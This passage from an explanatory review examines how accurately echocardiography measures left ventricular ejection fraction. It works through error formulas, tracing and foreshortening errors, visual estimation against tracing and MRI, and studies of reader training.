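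$$EF = 1 - \frac{V_{ES}}{V_{ED}}$$

Suppose a reader's full volume is off by a fraction ε_D and the empty volume by a fraction ε_S, so that +0.10 means 10% too large. The measured ratio of the volumes is then the true ratio times (1 + ε_S)/(1 + ε_D). For small errors this factor is close to 1 + ε_S − ε_D. The true ratio is 1 − EF, which gives

$$\text{error in EF} \approx -(1 - EF)(\varepsilon_S - \varepsilon_D)$$

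Only the difference between the two fractional errors matters. If both errors have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation r, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − r), and the typical error in EF is

$$\sigma_{EF} \approx (1 - EF)\,\sigma\,\sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

With a volume error of 14% and a correlation of 0.5, the square root equals 1. The EF error is then 0.4 × 14 = 5.6 points for a heart with an EF of 60%, and 0.7 × 14 = 9.8 points for one with an EF of 30%. Equally careful tracing therefore gives a less certain EF in the weaker heart. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because weak hearts are usually large and a border error of a given width is a smaller share of a large volume.

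The correlation r matters as much as σ. At an EF of 60%, a 14% error in each volume produces an EF error of 7.9 points if the two volume errors are unrelated (r = 0), but only 2.5 points if r = 0.9. Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues measured r = 0.52 and a 13.8% error for a program's outlines, although in area rather than volume. Knackstedt and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between the full and empty volumes, but that number probably can't be used as r because it seems to include differences between patients. A big heart is big in both frames no matter who traces it, which raises the correlation between the volumes.

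### Habits that cancel and habits that do not

A reader who overestimates every volume by 10% still gets the correct EF. A ventricle that holds 120 ml before it contracts and 60 ml after would be measured at 132 ml and 66 ml, and both pairs give an EF of 50%. Mor-Avi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 92 patients at four hospitals, where volumes from three-dimensional ultrasound were 29% below MRI before contraction and 27% below after it. According to Wood and colleagues, the EF in that study was only 3 points too low on average, although the limits of agreement were 22 points either side.

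A reader who is generous with the border, though, is more likely to place it a roughly constant distance too far out than to enlarge both volumes by the same percentage, and that error does not cancel when the EF is calculated. If the ventricle is modelled as a sphere, volumes of 120 ml and 60 ml correspond to radii of 3.06 and 2.43 cm. Moving both surfaces outward by 2 mm gives 145 ml and 76 ml, and the EF falls from 50% to 47.6%. The full ventricle grows by 21% and the contracted one by 27%, because 2 mm is a larger share of the smaller radius. Moving both surfaces inward by 2 mm raises the EF to 52.7%.

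A constant error in millilitres is worse still, and *Assessment of left ventricular ejection fraction in patients eligible for ICD therapy* found one in people who qualified for a defibrillator. Compared with MRI, two-dimensional ultrasound underestimated the volume of the full ventricle by 71 ml on average and that of the empty one by 70 ml. The volume pumped per beat was therefore about right, but the EF was too high. For example, a ventricle that empties from 280 ml to 210 ml has an EF of 25%. Subtracting 70 ml from both volumes gives 210 and 140 ml, and an EF of 33%.

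Knackstedt and colleagues found that doctors who drew larger outlines got higher EFs, the opposite of what the sphere predicts. These doctors must therefore have enlarged the full ventricle proportionally more than the empty one. For the EF to rise from 49% to 53.5%, the ratio of empty to full volume has to fall from 0.51 to 0.465, so the full volume must have grown about 10% more than the empty one. In the 120 ml sphere, moving the border outward by about 1 mm adds 10% to the volume.

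One possible reason is that the muscular ridges stand apart in a full ventricle, which leaves more choice about where to draw the line than in an empty one, where they press together. Outlines of the full ventricle varied slightly more, by 3.6 mm compared with 3.4 mm for the empty one.

A wider outline can give a more accurate volume. In the four-hospital study, the most experienced users traced as far outward as possible to include the ridges, and their volumes were 19% and 15% below MRI. Less experienced users followed the sharpest change in brightness, which often runs along the inner tips of the ridges, and volumes from the least experienced hospital were 36% and 39% below MRI. The eight doctors who drew large outlines in Knackstedt's study may therefore have had the most accurate volumes in their group.

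### Errors that come before the tracing

Outside a study, readers choose their own frames, and the accepted definitions allow more than one choice. *Real-Time Automatic Ejection Fraction and Foreshortening Detection Using Deep Learning* (Smistad, Østvik and colleagues, 2020) gives two definitions for each frame. End-diastole is either the frame after the mitral valve closes or the frame with the largest volume. End-systole is either the frame after the aortic valve closes or the frame with the smallest volume. The electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical signal, is unreliable for finding end-systole.

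The volume changes slowly near both moments, so missing either by one or two frames usually has little effect. But if the correct frames are those with the largest and smallest volumes, a miss can only lower the EF, because it makes the full volume too small or the empty one too large. When a reader misses both frames, the errors add up. For example, measuring 117 ml instead of 120 and 63 ml instead of 60 lowers the EF from 50% to 46%.

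EF also varies from beat to beat. Wood and colleagues cite a variation of up to 5.8%, and they add that EF shifts with blood pressure, heart rate and the force of contraction. Two readers who trace different beats of one recording may therefore get different EFs when both trace accurately. Even a single reader combines two beats when using the biplane method.

Foreshortening happens before tracing, while the sonographer is holding the probe. If the probe sits slightly off the apex, the image plane cuts through the side of the ventricle and shows a false tip. Smistad and colleagues point out that the error is hard to see in a still frame, because its main signs are a short ventricle and an apex that moves during the beat. *How to Perform Cardiac Contrast-Enhanced Ultrasound (cCEUS)* adds that a normal apex is usually triangular when the ventricle has emptied, so a rounded one is suspicious.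 A German expert proposal, *How can common errors in left heart echocardiography be avoided?*, recommends checking that the ventricle's length differs by no more than 10% between the two views.

Even skilled operators foreshorten the left ventricle, making it look shorter than it is. In *Real-time guiding by deep learning during echocardiography to reduce left ventricular foreshortening* (2023), Sabo, Pettersen and colleagues had two sonographers and a cardiologist scan each of 88 patients without the patient leaving the bench. Every sonographer had done at least 2,000 echocardiograms. In the first phase, before they had the deep learning guidance, their images showed the ventricle 3 to 4 mm too short on average. It was at least 5 mm too short in about a quarter of their examinations, compared with a tenth of the cardiologists'.

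Reference works disagree about how foreshortening affects the EF. Sabo and colleagues write that it raises the EF, while the review *Perioperative 3D transoesophageal echocardiography. Part 2* says that it lowers it. Either can happen, depending on how much of the ventricle the image plane misses when the ventricle is full and when it is empty. The cylinder from the earlier worked example is 9 cm long when full and 8 cm when empty, and has an EF of 43.1%. If the image loses 5 mm of length in both frames, the full volume drops by 6%, but the EF rises only to 43.5%. If the image loses 5 mm only in the full frame, the EF falls to 39.8%. The loss can differ between frames when the apex moves in and out of the plane.

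Readers also partly correct for foreshortening without being told to. For every millimetre of foreshortening, the sonographers in Sabo's study traced the ventricle 0.3 mm longer than the image showed, extending the tip of the outline into what looked like muscle. The software also reduces the error by applying the longer of the two lengths to both views. These corrections may be why better images did not produce better agreement.

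In the second phase, a program that displayed the ventricle's length during the scan cut average foreshortening to 0.5 mm for the sonographer who used it. Agreement with the cardiologist's EF did not improve; the intraclass correlation was 0.77 with the display and 0.83 without it, a difference within the margin of error. Sabo and colleagues conclude that differences in tracing mattered more than a few millimetres of length. They excluded patients whose images were poor enough to need contrast. Less practised operators would probably have foreshortened more and gained more from the display.

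*Real-time deep learning-based image guiding and automated left ventricular measurements* (Pettersen, Sabo and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up analysis of 47 of these patients, in which a sonographer and a cardiologist each scanned the patient and traced their own images. The coefficient of variation for their total disagreement was 15% for the full volume, 19% for the empty volume and 9% for the EF. The paper labels the EF figure as percentage points, but it probably means 9% of the EF, because the same label on a measure of muscle shortening that averaged 16% would imply an implausible scatter of 11 points. At these patients' average EF of 53%, 9% is about 5 points.

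The volume formula also adds error. According to *Beyond Simpson's Rule*, it assumes that the two views cut each elliptical cross-section exactly along its long and short axes. If a cross-section measures 6 by 4 cm and the sonographer's planes run diagonally, both views show a width of 4.7 cm. The calculated area is then 17.4 cm² instead of 18.8 cm², or 8% too small.

If the planes are off by the same amount in both frames, most of this error cancels in the EF. It is less likely to cancel when part of the wall has stopped moving, because the ventricle then changes shape as it empties. Two readers of the same images share the error, so they don't notice it. It shows up when another sonographer turns the probe differently or a hospital changes its software. Manufacturers modify the formula to relax these assumptions in ways the published literature does not describe, so two programs can calculate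 different volumes from identical tracings.

### Contrast agent and three-dimensional ultrasound

If readers disagree mainly because they cannot see the border, a contrast agent should help. Its bubbles fill the gaps between the ridges, so the bright area ends at the compact muscle. Three-dimensional ultrasound records the whole ventricle at once, which addresses foreshortening and the assumptions about shape.

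Hoffmann, Barletta and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Left Ventricular Volumes and Function*, tested both in 63 patients at four European centres. Two readers with at least five years of experience measured every set of images independently. The table gives the variability between the two readers as a percentage of the measurement.

| Method | Full volume | Empty volume | EF |
|---|---|---|---|
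| Two-dimensional ultrasound | 19.7% | 34.5% | 14.3% |
| Two-dimensional with contrast | 9.7% | 15.6% | 8.0% |
| Three-dimensional ultrasound | 28.0% | 24.6% | 14.3% |
| Three-dimensional with contrast | 9.6% | 15.0% | 7.4% |
| Cardiac MRI | 4.5% | 8.5% | 7.9% |

Contrast cut the variability in EF from roughly 8 points to a little over 4, at an average EF of about 55%. Three-dimensional imaging without contrast did not make the EF more consistent and made the full volume less consistent, which suggests that in these patients a blurred border was a bigger problem than the shape assumptions. Even with contrast, the limits of agreement between the two readers of the two-dimensional images were −10 to +18 points, compared with −13 to +27 without it.

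Contrast also moved the traced line outward. The average full volume rose from 107 to 129 ml and the average empty volume from 48 to 59 ml, increases of 21% and 23%. EF changed little, from 56% to 54%, because both volumes grew by nearly the same fraction.

The formula can be used in reverse to estimate from the table how much of the readers' error cancels. The variability in volumes and EF fits a correlation r of about 0.9 for two-dimensional ultrasound without contrast, about 0.8 with contrast and about 0.6 for MRI. The first two are probably too high, because a strong heart has little blood left after it contracts, so a large percentage error in that volume hardly affects the EF. Still, the pattern explains why MRI readers agreed about twice as well on volumes as readers of contrast ultrasound but no better on the EF, because the MRI readers' errors were smaller but offset one another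 less.

An obvious weakness of the study is that Bracco, which makes the contrast agent, paid for it. A Bracco employee also helped design the study and organised its conduct, but had no influence on the analysis. The readers could not be blinded to contrast because it is visible in the image. An earlier study by Malm and colleagues supports the main result. It found that contrast narrowed the limits of agreement between readers of two-dimensional images from ±15.4 to ±6.4 points, as tabulated by Wood and colleagues.

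The evidence on three-dimensional ultrasound is less consistent. In another study in the same review, Jacobs and colleagues found limits of agreement between readers of ±18 points for the biplane method but only ±4 points, around a bias of 3, for three-dimensional scans. Thavendiranathan and colleagues found three-dimensional ultrasound without contrast to be the most reproducible method. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that this study used semi-automatic tracing only for the scans without contrast and admitted only patients with good images, whereas many of Hoffmann's patients had poor images. Three-dimensional imaging seems to help when the border is already visible.

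Both techniques have practical drawbacks. Contrast requires a line into a vein, and Knackstedt and colleagues note that not every laboratory uses it routinely. Most three-dimensional scans stitch together several heartbeats, so the patient needs a steady heart rhythm and has to stay still and hold their breath. They also record fewer images per second. Hoffmann's contrast scans reached 17 to 20, or one image every 50 to 60 milliseconds. At 100 beats a minute, that leaves 10 to 12 images per beat, and the true end-diastole and end-systole can fall between two images.

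## Is the visual estimate or the tracing closer to the truth?

To find out which method is more accurate, researchers need a measurement from outside echocardiography, and they have mostly used three. In contrast ventriculography, a cardiologist threads a catheter into the left ventricle, injects dye and films the chamber with X-rays. In radionuclide angiography, a radioactive tracer circulates with the blood, and a camera counts the radiation from the ventricle, which rises and falls with the volume of blood inside. In cardiac MRI, a scanner takes images of the ventricle in a stack of slices, and a reader or a program outlines the cavity in each slice.

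### Studies that favoured the eye

Visual estimation did better than measurement in two early comparisons. Amico, Lichtenberg and colleagues (1989), in *Superiority of visual versus computerized echocardiographic estimation*, compared seven echocardiographic methods of estimating EF with radionuclide angiography. They enrolled 44 patients regardless of image quality, and only 23 had apical views good enough to trace. In every subgroup, an experienced cardiologist's visual estimate from the videotape correlated best with the radionuclide EF.

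Mueller, Stauffer and colleagues (1991), in *Subjective visual echocardiographic estimate of left ventricular ejection fraction*, studied 40 consecutive patients who were having contrast ventriculography. Three observers each estimated the EF from a complete echocardiogram without knowing the X-ray result. Their estimates correlated with it at 0.75, 0.84 and 0.81, compared with 0.49 for Simpson's formula. With 40 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.90 for a correlation of 0.81 and from 0.21 to 0.70 for one of 0.49, so the visual estimates probably do correlate better, but how much better is uncertain.

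The Simpson's formula in that study used only the four-chamber view, so the result is weak evidence about the biplane method that guidelines recommend. Two much cruder formulas, which use only the ventricle's width along one line of ultrasound, reached a correlation of 0.80 and matched visual estimation. The problem was therefore tracing a single view on 1991 equipment, rather than measurement in general. Every correlation improved in the 23 patients with more than 75% of the inner border visible, but tracing still lagged. Mueller and colleagues also found that one observer consistently read higher than the other two, and they advised echocardiographers to test themselves against ventriculography.

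Newer machines use second harmonic imaging, which builds the picture from echoes at twice the transmitted frequency and usually shows the border more clearly. *Visually estimated left ventricular ejection fraction by echocardiography* (Gudmundsson, Rydberg and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with such a machine in 89 patients in Malmö, most of whom had just had a heart attack. Visual estimates correlated at 0.90 with biplane tracing and at 0.92 with a wall motion score, the average of the reader's grades for 16 segments of the wall.

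Gudmundsson and colleagues had no external reference. They argued that visual estimates must be accurate because they correlated best with the ultrasound methods that track nuclear imaging best. But one investigator made every reading from the same images, which would produce high correlations even if that person misjudged the hearts. The investigator made the readings at different times, without access to earlier results, but the researchers concede that a reader's visual impression affects where the traced border goes. They suggest that this probably only makes tracing more precise, which assumes that the visual estimate is right, the very thing the study set out to test.

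The closest agreement was in the study by Shahgaldi and colleagues, described earlier, in which two readers assessed 30 mostly healthy hearts. Their visual estimates averaged 0.5 points above a three-dimensional ultrasound measurement, with limits of agreement of −7.9 to +6.9 points. Software drew the three-dimensional outlines, and nobody adjusted them. The reference was also an ultrasound scan made by the same operator, so a wall that ultrasound shows poorly could cause errors in both methods. Three-dimensional ultrasound had wide limits of agreement with MRI in the four-hospital study that Wood and colleagues reviewed, so an estimate can fall within 8 points of such a measurement and still be much further from the truth.

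The sample also made a low bias easy to achieve. The average EF was 55%, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, so a reader who answered 55% for every patient would have had almost no bias and limits of agreement of about ±17 points. The actual readers did much better. *A Prospective Study of Comparison of Left Ventricular Volumes and Function* (2026) also reports a good correlation between eyeballing and three-dimensional ultrasound in weak ventricles.

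### What a correlation leaves out

Most of the evidence for the eye consists of correlations, and a high correlation is compatible with large errors. If a reader's errors are unrelated to the true EF, the correlation between the readings and the truth is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

where σ_T is the standard deviation of the patients' true EFs and σ_E that of the reader's errors. With σ_T = 15 points and σ_E = 7 points, r = 15/√(225 + 49), or about 0.91. Most papers would call that excellent. Yet 95% of the errors span 14 points either side, so a patient with a true EF of 40% could get any reading from 26% to 54%.

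The same reader looks very different in other groups of patients:

| Standard deviation of true EFs | Correlation with the truth | Range of 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points, healthy and failing hearts mixed | 0.91 | ±14 points |
| 10 points | 0.82 | ±14 points |
| 5 points, for example only weak hearts | 0.58 | ±14 points |

Correlation also ignores bias. A reader who is always exactly 8 points too low has a correlation of 1.

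The figures of Gudmundsson and colleagues allow a direct check. The visual estimates had a standard deviation of 14.9 points and the biplane tracings one of 14.3. With a correlation of 0.898, the standard deviation of the differences is

$$\sqrt{14.9^2 + 14.3^2 - 2(0.898)(14.9)(14.3)} \approx 6.6 \text{ points}$$

The limits of agreement were therefore about 13 points above and below an average difference of 2.5 points. The paper's title accurately calls the two methods "closely correlated", but a doctor could not use them interchangeably for a patient near a treatment threshold.

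### The case against the eye

In *Reliability of reporting left ventricular systolic function by echocardiography*, McGowan and Cleland (2003) avoided the problem by collecting limits of agreement from 25 studies that compared ultrasound with nuclear imaging or contrast ventriculography.

| Method | Median limits of agreement | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson's rule | ±18 points | ±7 to ±25 |
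| Wall motion score | ±16 points | ±13 to ±20 |
| Visual estimate | ±19 points | ±16 to ±24 |

On average, no method gave estimates that were far too high or too low. The limits of agreement for visual estimation were poor, at ±19 points, but those for tracing were only one point narrower. Results varied far more between studies of the same method than between methods, which suggests that the patients, the images and the laboratory matter more than the choice between eye and tracing. The best tracing study had limits of ±7, narrower than any visual study, so tracing may benefit more from good conditions. Shahgaldi's limits of about ±7 for the eye are also far narrower than those of any visual study in the review, which is another reason not to generalise from them.

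*A comparison of visual and quantitative assessment of left ventricular ejection fraction* (2011) reported a worse result for visual estimation, an average underestimate of 8.4 points compared with software measurements. But the 18 clinicians in that study were watching MRI films, not ultrasound. They estimated the EFs of 44 patients, first from a four-chamber view, then with a two-chamber view added, then with a stack of short-axis slices. The extra views barely reduced the bias, which was still 7.9 points at the end. The bias was 17.4 points for mildly impaired hearts, 4.9 for moderately impaired ones and about 1 for severely impaired ones. The estimates correlated strongly with the software measurements throughout.

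These readers may have reported the loss of area on the screen instead of the loss of volume, a mistake that experienced readers of ultrasound learn to avoid. If a ventricle keeps its shape as it empties, this makes the estimate about 12 points too low at an EF of 47% but only 6 points too low at 20%. The observed errors also grow with EF, but more steeply. The 2003 review found no bias as large as 8.4 points in ultrasound readings, so this result can't be carried over to echocardiography, but it does show that a reader without the right calibration can be far off even on very clear images.

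In Raksamani, Noirit and Chaikittisilpa (2023), *Comparison of visual estimation and quantitative measurement of left ventricular ejection fraction*, seven anaesthetists with no training in echocardiography graded 35 scans by eye after ten minutes of reading about the method. The scans were made with a probe in the oesophagus. The researchers had traced each ventricle and chosen seven scans from each of five grades. The anaesthetists chose the correct grade in 49% of 245 readings and came within one grade in 93%. They did best at the extremes (65% correct) and worst on mildly reduced (27%) and moderately reduced (29%) function.

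The narrow grades explain much of the low score. Mildly reduced function covers only the ten points from 40% to 50%, and the limits of agreement for those scans, −23 to +27 points, imply errors with a standard deviation of nearly 13 points. A reader with errors that large would pick the correct ten-point grade about 30% of the time, close to the observed 27%. Even if the standard deviation were 7 points, the reader would be right only about half the time. The 93% figure is less impressive given that answering "mildly reduced" for every scan would have come within one grade in 60% of cases. The correlation with the tracings was 0.82, about the same as for Mueller's observers, which again shows how little can be learned from the correlation.

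Doctors with specialist ultrasound training did far better in *Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction Assessment by Emergency Physician-Performed Bedside Echocardiography* (2021). Two emergency physicians judged bedside scans of 113 patients by eye, and their kappas against the cardiology department's tracings were 0.94 and 0.97. Two simple measurements on the same scans agreed much less well with the tracings, with kappas of 0.66 to 0.70 for the shortening of the ventricle's diameter and about 0.4 for the distance between the mitral valve and the septum. The agreement by eye is surprisingly high, since the tracings came from a separate examination and two people tracing the same images usually get ejection fractions several points apart. Broad categories or many clearly normal hearts could produce kappas this high.

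In *Computer-assisted determination of left ventricular endocardial borders reduces variability* (2008), expert readers sorted hearts into four EF categories by eye. Their kappa was 0.44 against hand tracing and 0.52 against myocardial perfusion imaging, a nuclear scan of the heart muscle. The visual and nuclear categories matched in 164 of 295 comparisons (56%). Of the 20 hearts with an EF below 30% on the nuclear scan, the readers placed 8 in that category and 12 in the next one up.

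### How much the reference methods disagree

All these comparisons assume that the reference is correct. Pellikka, She and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption in *Variability in Ejection Fraction Measured By Echocardiography, Gated Single-Photon Emission Computed Tomography*, using data from STICH, a trial of bypass surgery in people with blocked coronary arteries and an EF of 35% or less. Patients came from 127 hospitals in 26 countries, and many had more than one kind of scan. A separate central laboratory measured each kind without seeing the others' results. One kind, gated SPECT, is a nuclear scan in which a rotating camera records a tracer in the heart muscle and software finds the walls.

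| Comparison | Patients | Average size of difference | Within 5 points | Correlation | Width of limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biplane tracing and SPECT | 385 | 5.9 points | 54% | 0.60 | 28 points |
| SPECT and MRI | 134 | 5.9 points | 49% | 0.66 | 30 points |
| Biplane tracing and MRI | 204 | 7.3 points | 43% | 0.49 | 35 points |

SPECT and MRI, neither of which uses ultrasound, disagreed with each other about as much as SPECT and tracing did, so a reader who matched MRI perfectly would still have looked mediocre when judged against SPECT. Changes in the patient between scans explain little of the disagreement. The scans were typically one to three days apart, and in the 33 patients who had ultrasound and MRI on the same day, the average difference was even larger, at 8.6 points. Good image quality did not reduce the disagreement either.

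Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. The MRI laboratory in STICH counted the papillary muscles, the finger-like muscles that anchor the mitral valve, as part of the cavity. The MRI readers in *Routine echocardiographic measurements in clinical practice* counted them as wall. A ventricle that empties from 120 to 48 ml has an EF of 60%. Counting, for example, 8 ml of papillary muscle as cavity in both volumes lowers the EF to 56%.

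MRI readers also disagree. Rayarao, Doyle and colleagues (2016), in *A model argument for accurate EF*, put the typical standard deviation between them at 4 to 7.5 points. They add that readers commonly adjust an MRI-based EF after looking at the images, so some of the reference values may already contain a visual estimate. Researchers can check MRI against a moving model of a heart because they know its true volumes, which they don't know for a patient's heart. Jaap Michiel Groen and colleagues at the University of Groningen did this and found that MRI consistently underestimated the EF, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *MRI MDCT err in estimating cardiac functional parameters*. Dual-source CT, a fast X-ray scan, came closest to the true EF.

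More recently, *Discordance in left ventricular assessment by CMR vs. echocardiography* (Betemariam, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) compared ultrasound and MRI, again using independent central laboratories, in 373 patients from REVIVED, a trial of procedures to reopen blocked arteries in people with weak hearts. The average EF was 31.4% by ultrasound and 25.8% by MRI, and the limits of agreement ran from 24 points lower on MRI to 13 points higher. The correlation was 0.41. The scans were often weeks apart, but the correlation was still only 0.43 among the 199 patients who had both within 60 days.

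A third of the patients with an EF below 35% on MRI had an EF of 35% or more on ultrasound. Of these, 45% received a defibrillator, compared with 61% of those with an EF below 35% on both tests. The doctors' reasons are unknown, but the higher ultrasound reading is an obvious possibility.

The correlations of 0.41 and 0.49 in the trials are far lower than the 0.93 between traced ultrasound and MRI in *Routine echocardiographic measurements in clinical practice*, but much of the difference comes from which patients were included. The trials admitted only people with weak hearts, and a narrow range of EFs lowers the correlation. The 63 people in the MRI comparison ranged from healthy volunteers to patients with failing hearts, and the middle half of their EFs ran from 27% to 62%. Their traced volumes were too small, by 44 ml on average for the full ventricle and 26 ml for the empty one, but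 the EF was off by only 0.6 points on average.

In REVIVED, ultrasound and MRI readings had standard deviations of 9.6 and 7.9 points and a correlation of 0.41, which gives a covariance of about 31. If the two methods' errors are independent, this covariance equals the variance of the true EFs, so the true EFs had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. The rest of the variation is error, including any real change between scans, with a standard deviation of about 7.8 points for ultrasound and 5.6 for MRI. In a clinic where true EFs had a standard deviation of 15 points, the same errors would produce a correlation of 0.83. The 2026 study's correlation of 0.93 could be higher still because it used only images clear enough to measure and did both scans within three days.

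The same calculation for STICH gives an error of about 8.5 points for MRI and 4.9 for tracing. This estimate is rougher because the published standard deviations cover all patients who had each scan, not only those who had both. But it shows why a disagreement between ultrasound and MRI does not by itself prove the ultrasound wrong.

### Eye and tracing against the same MRI scans

STICH also had both visual estimates and tracings for many patients. The two differed by only 2.7 points on average, much less than either differed from MRI. This agreement is suspiciously close, because one laboratory produced both and whoever made the second could easily have known the first. Hoffmann's two readers, who worked independently on the same images, differed from each other far more.

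Pellikka and colleagues checked whether each method put patients on the same side of 35% as MRI did. Visual estimates matched MRI in 296 of 375 patients (79%), and biplane tracing matched it in 152 of 204 (75%). This test is nearly useless for comparing the methods because the trial's entry rule left most patients at 35% or below. MRI placed 295 of the 375 patients there, so giving that answer for everyone would have been right only one time fewer than visual estimation. Among the 204 patients with tracings, it would have been right 168 times, more often than tracing. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.27 for visual estimation and 0.25 for tracing, a negligible difference.

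The two methods made different mistakes. Among patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or below on MRI, the visual estimate was above 35% in 8% of patients and the tracing in 20%. Among those above 35% on MRI, the visual estimate was 35% or below in 69% and the tracing in 50%. The visual readings therefore tended to be low. Readers who knew that every patient had qualified with a weak heart may have leaned toward the expected answer, whereas the formula used in tracing limits how much expectations can change the result.

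Direct comparisons also leave out the patients who are hardest to image. In STICH, the laboratory had a visual estimate for 1,941 of 1,948 patients but could do a biplane tracing in only 897, although hospitals had to submit acceptable scans before they could enrol anyone. MRI was also less common when the ultrasound images were poorer: 37% of patients with excellent images had one, compared with 16% of those with borderline images. For about half of the patients in STICH, the realistic alternative to a visual estimate was a tracing of one view or no tracing, and the comparisons with MRI are least informative about them.

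The estimate closest to MRI is not always the best one for a treatment decision. *Effects of Different LVEF Assessed by Echocardiography and CMR* (2020) found that ultrasound read higher than MRI when the EF was below 50%, especially below 35%, and about the same above that, though it notes that earlier studies disagree about the direction of the difference. It also urges caution in applying guideline thresholds to MRI, because the trials behind them used ultrasound to measure the EF. A patient with an EF of 38% on ultrasound and 32% on MRI qualifies for a defibrillator only by MRI. A trial that enrolled by ultrasound would probably have excluded this patient, so even if the MRI value is closer to the truth, the trial offers no direct evidence that the device would help.

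## Do experience, training and self-correction make readers better?

Readers can improve through years of practice, training that includes feedback on the right answer, or checking a result against the moving images before reporting it. The evidence is weakest for years of practice.

### Years of practice

In the studies by Cole's and Knackstedt's groups, readers with more years of echocardiography did no better than the others, but both groups compared readers with their colleagues instead of an outside measurement. Nabeshima, Namisaki and colleagues (2019) used MRI as an outside measurement in *Impact of a training program incorporating cardiac magnetic resonance imaging*. They asked 54 sonographers at five Japanese hospitals to trace the hearts of the same 15 patients, each of whom had an echocardiogram and an MRI on the same day. Seven of the patients had poor ultrasound images. The sonographers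 chose the beat and the frames themselves.

Sonographers with more than ten years of experience came within 10 points of the MRI EF in 51% of their tracings, compared with 57% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A large current caseload did not help either. Sonographers who did over 1,000 examinations a year got the full volume within 30 ml of MRI 37% of the time, while the others did so 52% of the time. The two groups' EFs were about equally close to MRI, probably because errors in the full and emptied volumes partly cancel.

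These sonographers had a median of 11 years in echocardiography, so they had long since passed the stage at which people learn fastest.

### How quickly beginners learn

Akinboboye, Sumner and colleagues (1995), in *Visual estimation of ejection fraction by two‐dimensional echocardiography*, asked a first-year cardiology fellow, a private cardiologist and an experienced echocardiographer to estimate the EF of 60 patients by eye. Each patient also had a nuclear scan within a month, and the readers learned its result immediately after each estimate. Their estimates correlated only marginally with the scans in the first 20 patients and significantly better in the next 20, but the correlation did not improve further after that.

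Akinboboye and colleagues concluded that visual estimation takes about 20 cases to learn. Gudmundsson and colleagues cite the same study as showing that a complete beginner would need about 60 to match an experienced reader. Both numbers are uncertain because the study had three readers and its correlations also depend on how much the hearts in each batch of 20 varied.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Learning curve-cumulative summation analysis of visual estimation of left ventricular function*, followed seven medical students who had never done echocardiography. After a one-hour lecture, the students sorted 100 emergency patients into four EF grades, and after each patient they saw the correct grade with an explanation. Based on a running score of their misses, the students needed an average of 56 cases to reach a preset standard, with a range of 40 to 71. Several students overcorrected.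 One rated the first four hearts too low and later ones too high, and swung back and forth before settling.

Four weeks later, five of the students graded 100 new patients without feedback, and each got at least 81% right. The anaesthetists in Raksamani's study, who had only ten minutes of reading as preparation, chose the correct grade 49% of the time. Lee's students probably had an easier test, though. The researchers excluded patients with an irregular rhythm, valve disease or previous heart surgery, and they did not balance the number of patients in each grade. The correct answers came from a cardiologist's tracings, so the students may also have learned that cardiologist's habits.

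### Training people who already read

Johri and colleagues (2011) trained 14 sonographers and 11 physicians from one laboratory, with 1 to 35 years of experience, according to the summary in NEJM Clinician. In three one-hour tutorials, the group discussed cases and agreed on an EF, guided by biplane tracings. When the readers estimated a new set of cases by eye three months later, their between-reader variability had fallen 40%, from 14 to 8.4 points. This closer agreement doesn't show that they became more accurate, because a group can agree on the wrong value.

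Thavendiranathan, Popovic and colleagues (2013), in *Improved Interobserver Variability and Accuracy of Echocardiographic Visual Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction*, used MRI as the reference. Their 31 readers were 11 sonographers and 20 cardiologists who each read eight to ten studies a day, according to the trade publication Cardiovascular Business. The readers estimated the EF in 30 patients who had an MRI within 48 hours. Each reader then received their error for every case. In a one-hour session, the group discussed the ten cases on which readers had differed most, and the readers also reviewed the ultrasound and MRI images side by side on their own. Two months after the first test, they read 20 new cases.

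| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Between-reader variability | 12.0 points | 9.7 points |
| Average distance from MRI | 7 points | 6 points |
| Estimates more than 5 points from MRI | 56% | 47% |

The gains are real but small, and the researchers called them modest. Nearly half the estimates were still off by more than 5 points. The 12.0 figure can't be compared with the 8.3-point spread in Cole's study. If errors follow a bell curve, an average distance of 7 points from MRI corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9. Readers can't scatter more around their own average than around MRI, so the 12.0 must describe something wider than the spread of single readings, such as the difference between two readers.

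The weakest readers improved most, but some of that improvement would have happened without training. A reader's average error over 30 cases varies by about 1 point through luck alone, which is as large as the average improvement. Readers who scored worst the first time had probably been unlucky as well as less skilled, so their second score would tend to be better anyway. All 31 readers took the training, so there was no untrained group to show how large this effect was.

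### The programme in five hospitals

Nabeshima and colleagues trained their sonographers to trace rather than estimate by eye. After the first test, the sonographers received the MRI volumes for all 15 patients, and an expert gave a four-hour hands-on lesson at each hospital. The main advice was to trace farther out, along the border between the spongy and the compacted muscle. The sonographers then had three months to practise if they wished, after which 51 of them traced images from 14 new patients with similar hearts and image quality.

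Before training, the readers underestimated both volumes and overestimated EF by an average of 9 points. After training, the average overestimate fell to 1 point, and the share of EFs within 10 points of MRI rose from 52% to 76%.

Nabeshima and colleagues also reported that agreement between sonographers got worse at two of the hospitals, which the paper labels C and E. They measured agreement by the coefficient of variation, the spread as a percentage of the average. It rose from 9.9% to 15.5% at C and from 8.7% to 14.6% at E. Multiplying each coefficient by the hospital's average EF gives the approximate spread in points:

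| Hospital | Average EF, before and after | Spread in points, before and after | Within 10 points of MRI, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44%, 41% | 4.8, 4.5 | 78%, 83% |
| B | 47%, 39% | 6.5, 5.8 | 65%, 76% |
| C | 52%, 40% | 5.1, 6.2 | 39%, 74% |
| D | 55%, 46% | 5.2, 4.3 | 36%, 71% |
| E | 51%, 41% | 4.4, 6.0 | 54%, 78% |
| All | 50%, 41% | 6.6, 6.3 | 52%, 76% |

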